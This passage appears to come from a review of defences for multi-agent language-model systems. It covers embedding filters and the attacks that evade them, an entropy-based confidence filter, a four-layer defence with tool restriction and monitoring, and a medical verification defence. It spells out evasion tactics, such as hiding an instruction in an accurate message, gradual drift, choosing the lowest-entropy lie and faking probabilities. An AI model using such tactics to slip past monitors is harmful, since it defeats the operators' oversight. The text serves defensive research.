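Results for G-Safeguard show why defences should be tested against attackers who know how they work. This earlier defence converts messages into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and looks for unusual ones. In tests by Luo and colleagues, it raised the share of correct answers from 30% to 59%. But Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, designed three attacks to get past such filters, and accuracy on general-knowledge questions was then 39% with or without G-Safeguard.

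A filter that scores messages by their embeddings can accept a malicious message that is close to an honest one. Suppose the filter accepts any message with a score of at least 0 and gives every honest message a score of at least γ. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance between embeddings, any message within γ/L of an honest one passes. An attacker can stay that close by adding a short instruction to a long, accurate message, or by changing its position gradually over several rounds. It can also stir up disagreement among the honest agents so that no message looks unusual.

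Zhang and colleagues propose looking at how confident the sender's model was as it wrote. At each step, a language model gives a probability p(v) to every possible next word or word fragment v. The entropy

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

is high when the model is undecided. The defence averages the highest entropies in a message, then drops messages with high averages or labels them so that receivers give them less weight.

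This raised accuracy under the three attacks from 39% to 53% for agents running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. Accuracy reached 63% against the gradual attack, close to the group's 65% with no attack and no defence, but stayed below 50% against the other two. When there was no attack, the defence lowered accuracy by at most 2 points and raised it by up to 7 across three models and three kinds of question.

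Removing suspicious messages early helps because honest agents soon begin to repeat what the attacker wrote. Without any filtering, a measure of how well confidence separated attackers from honest agents fell from 0.83 in the first round to 0.55 in the third. When the defence removed suspicious messages from the start, the measure fell only to 0.75. The decline was faster in densely connected groups.

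Zhang and colleagues aimed their attacks at embedding filters, so their results don't show how well the confidence-based defence works against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could write several versions of a lie and send the one with the lowest entropy. The defence also needs the sender's word probabilities, which an attacker running its own model could make up, so it is better suited to a group whose operator runs all the models.

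#### Several layers at once

The system that Paul and Nandy tested analyses financial documents and has an orchestrator, four specialists and an agent that writes the output. Besides signatures, it has three other layers:

- A filter at every agent checks the format and length of messages, and uses a classifier to look for instructions hidden in data.
- Each agent can use only the tools that its role requires.
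- A monitor looks for unusual patterns of communication, such as a message to an unexpected recipient.

| Route of attack | Success with safety instructions only | Success with all four layers |
|---|---|---|
| The user's input | 19% | 3.8% |
| Documents and tool outputs | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the orchestrator | 28% | 3.4% |
| Overall, as reported | 31.2% | 4.2% |

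The overall figure is puzzling because the four rates average 3.2% when weighted by the number of attacks of each type, but the difference is small compared with the improvement.

Restricting each agent's tools is probably the most dependable defence because it works even if no one recognises that a message is malicious. An agent that believes the message still can't use a tool it has no access to. In the tests, this defence blocked every attempt to use a forbidden tool, but it can't stop an agent from misusing the tools it needs for its job.

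All the layers together added 225 milliseconds to a task that normally took 4.8 seconds. False alarms may be a bigger problem than the delay, since the classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. If that rate applies independently to each of the 15 messages in a typical task, about 30% of runs in which every agent is honest would have at least one false alarm. Paul and Nandy don't report how this affects the finished work.

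The researchers prepared 50 versions of each attack and refined them to get past the safety instructions, but did not adapt them to the four layers. They warn that adaptive attackers may do better, and cite a review in which such attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences. A low success rate gives limited protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 4.2% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once.

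*The Model Knows Better* (2026) tests a defence for teams of medical agents against two kinds of attacker. The defence relies on the fact that a model that has followed a planted instruction will usually reject the same text when asked to check it against the observations in the case. Attacks designed to defeat each step of the defence succeeded in 19–52% of cases without it and 3–14% with it. An attacker who knew nothing about the defence, but could see the system's answers and try again, succeeded in 54–84% of cases without it and still in 27–35% with it.
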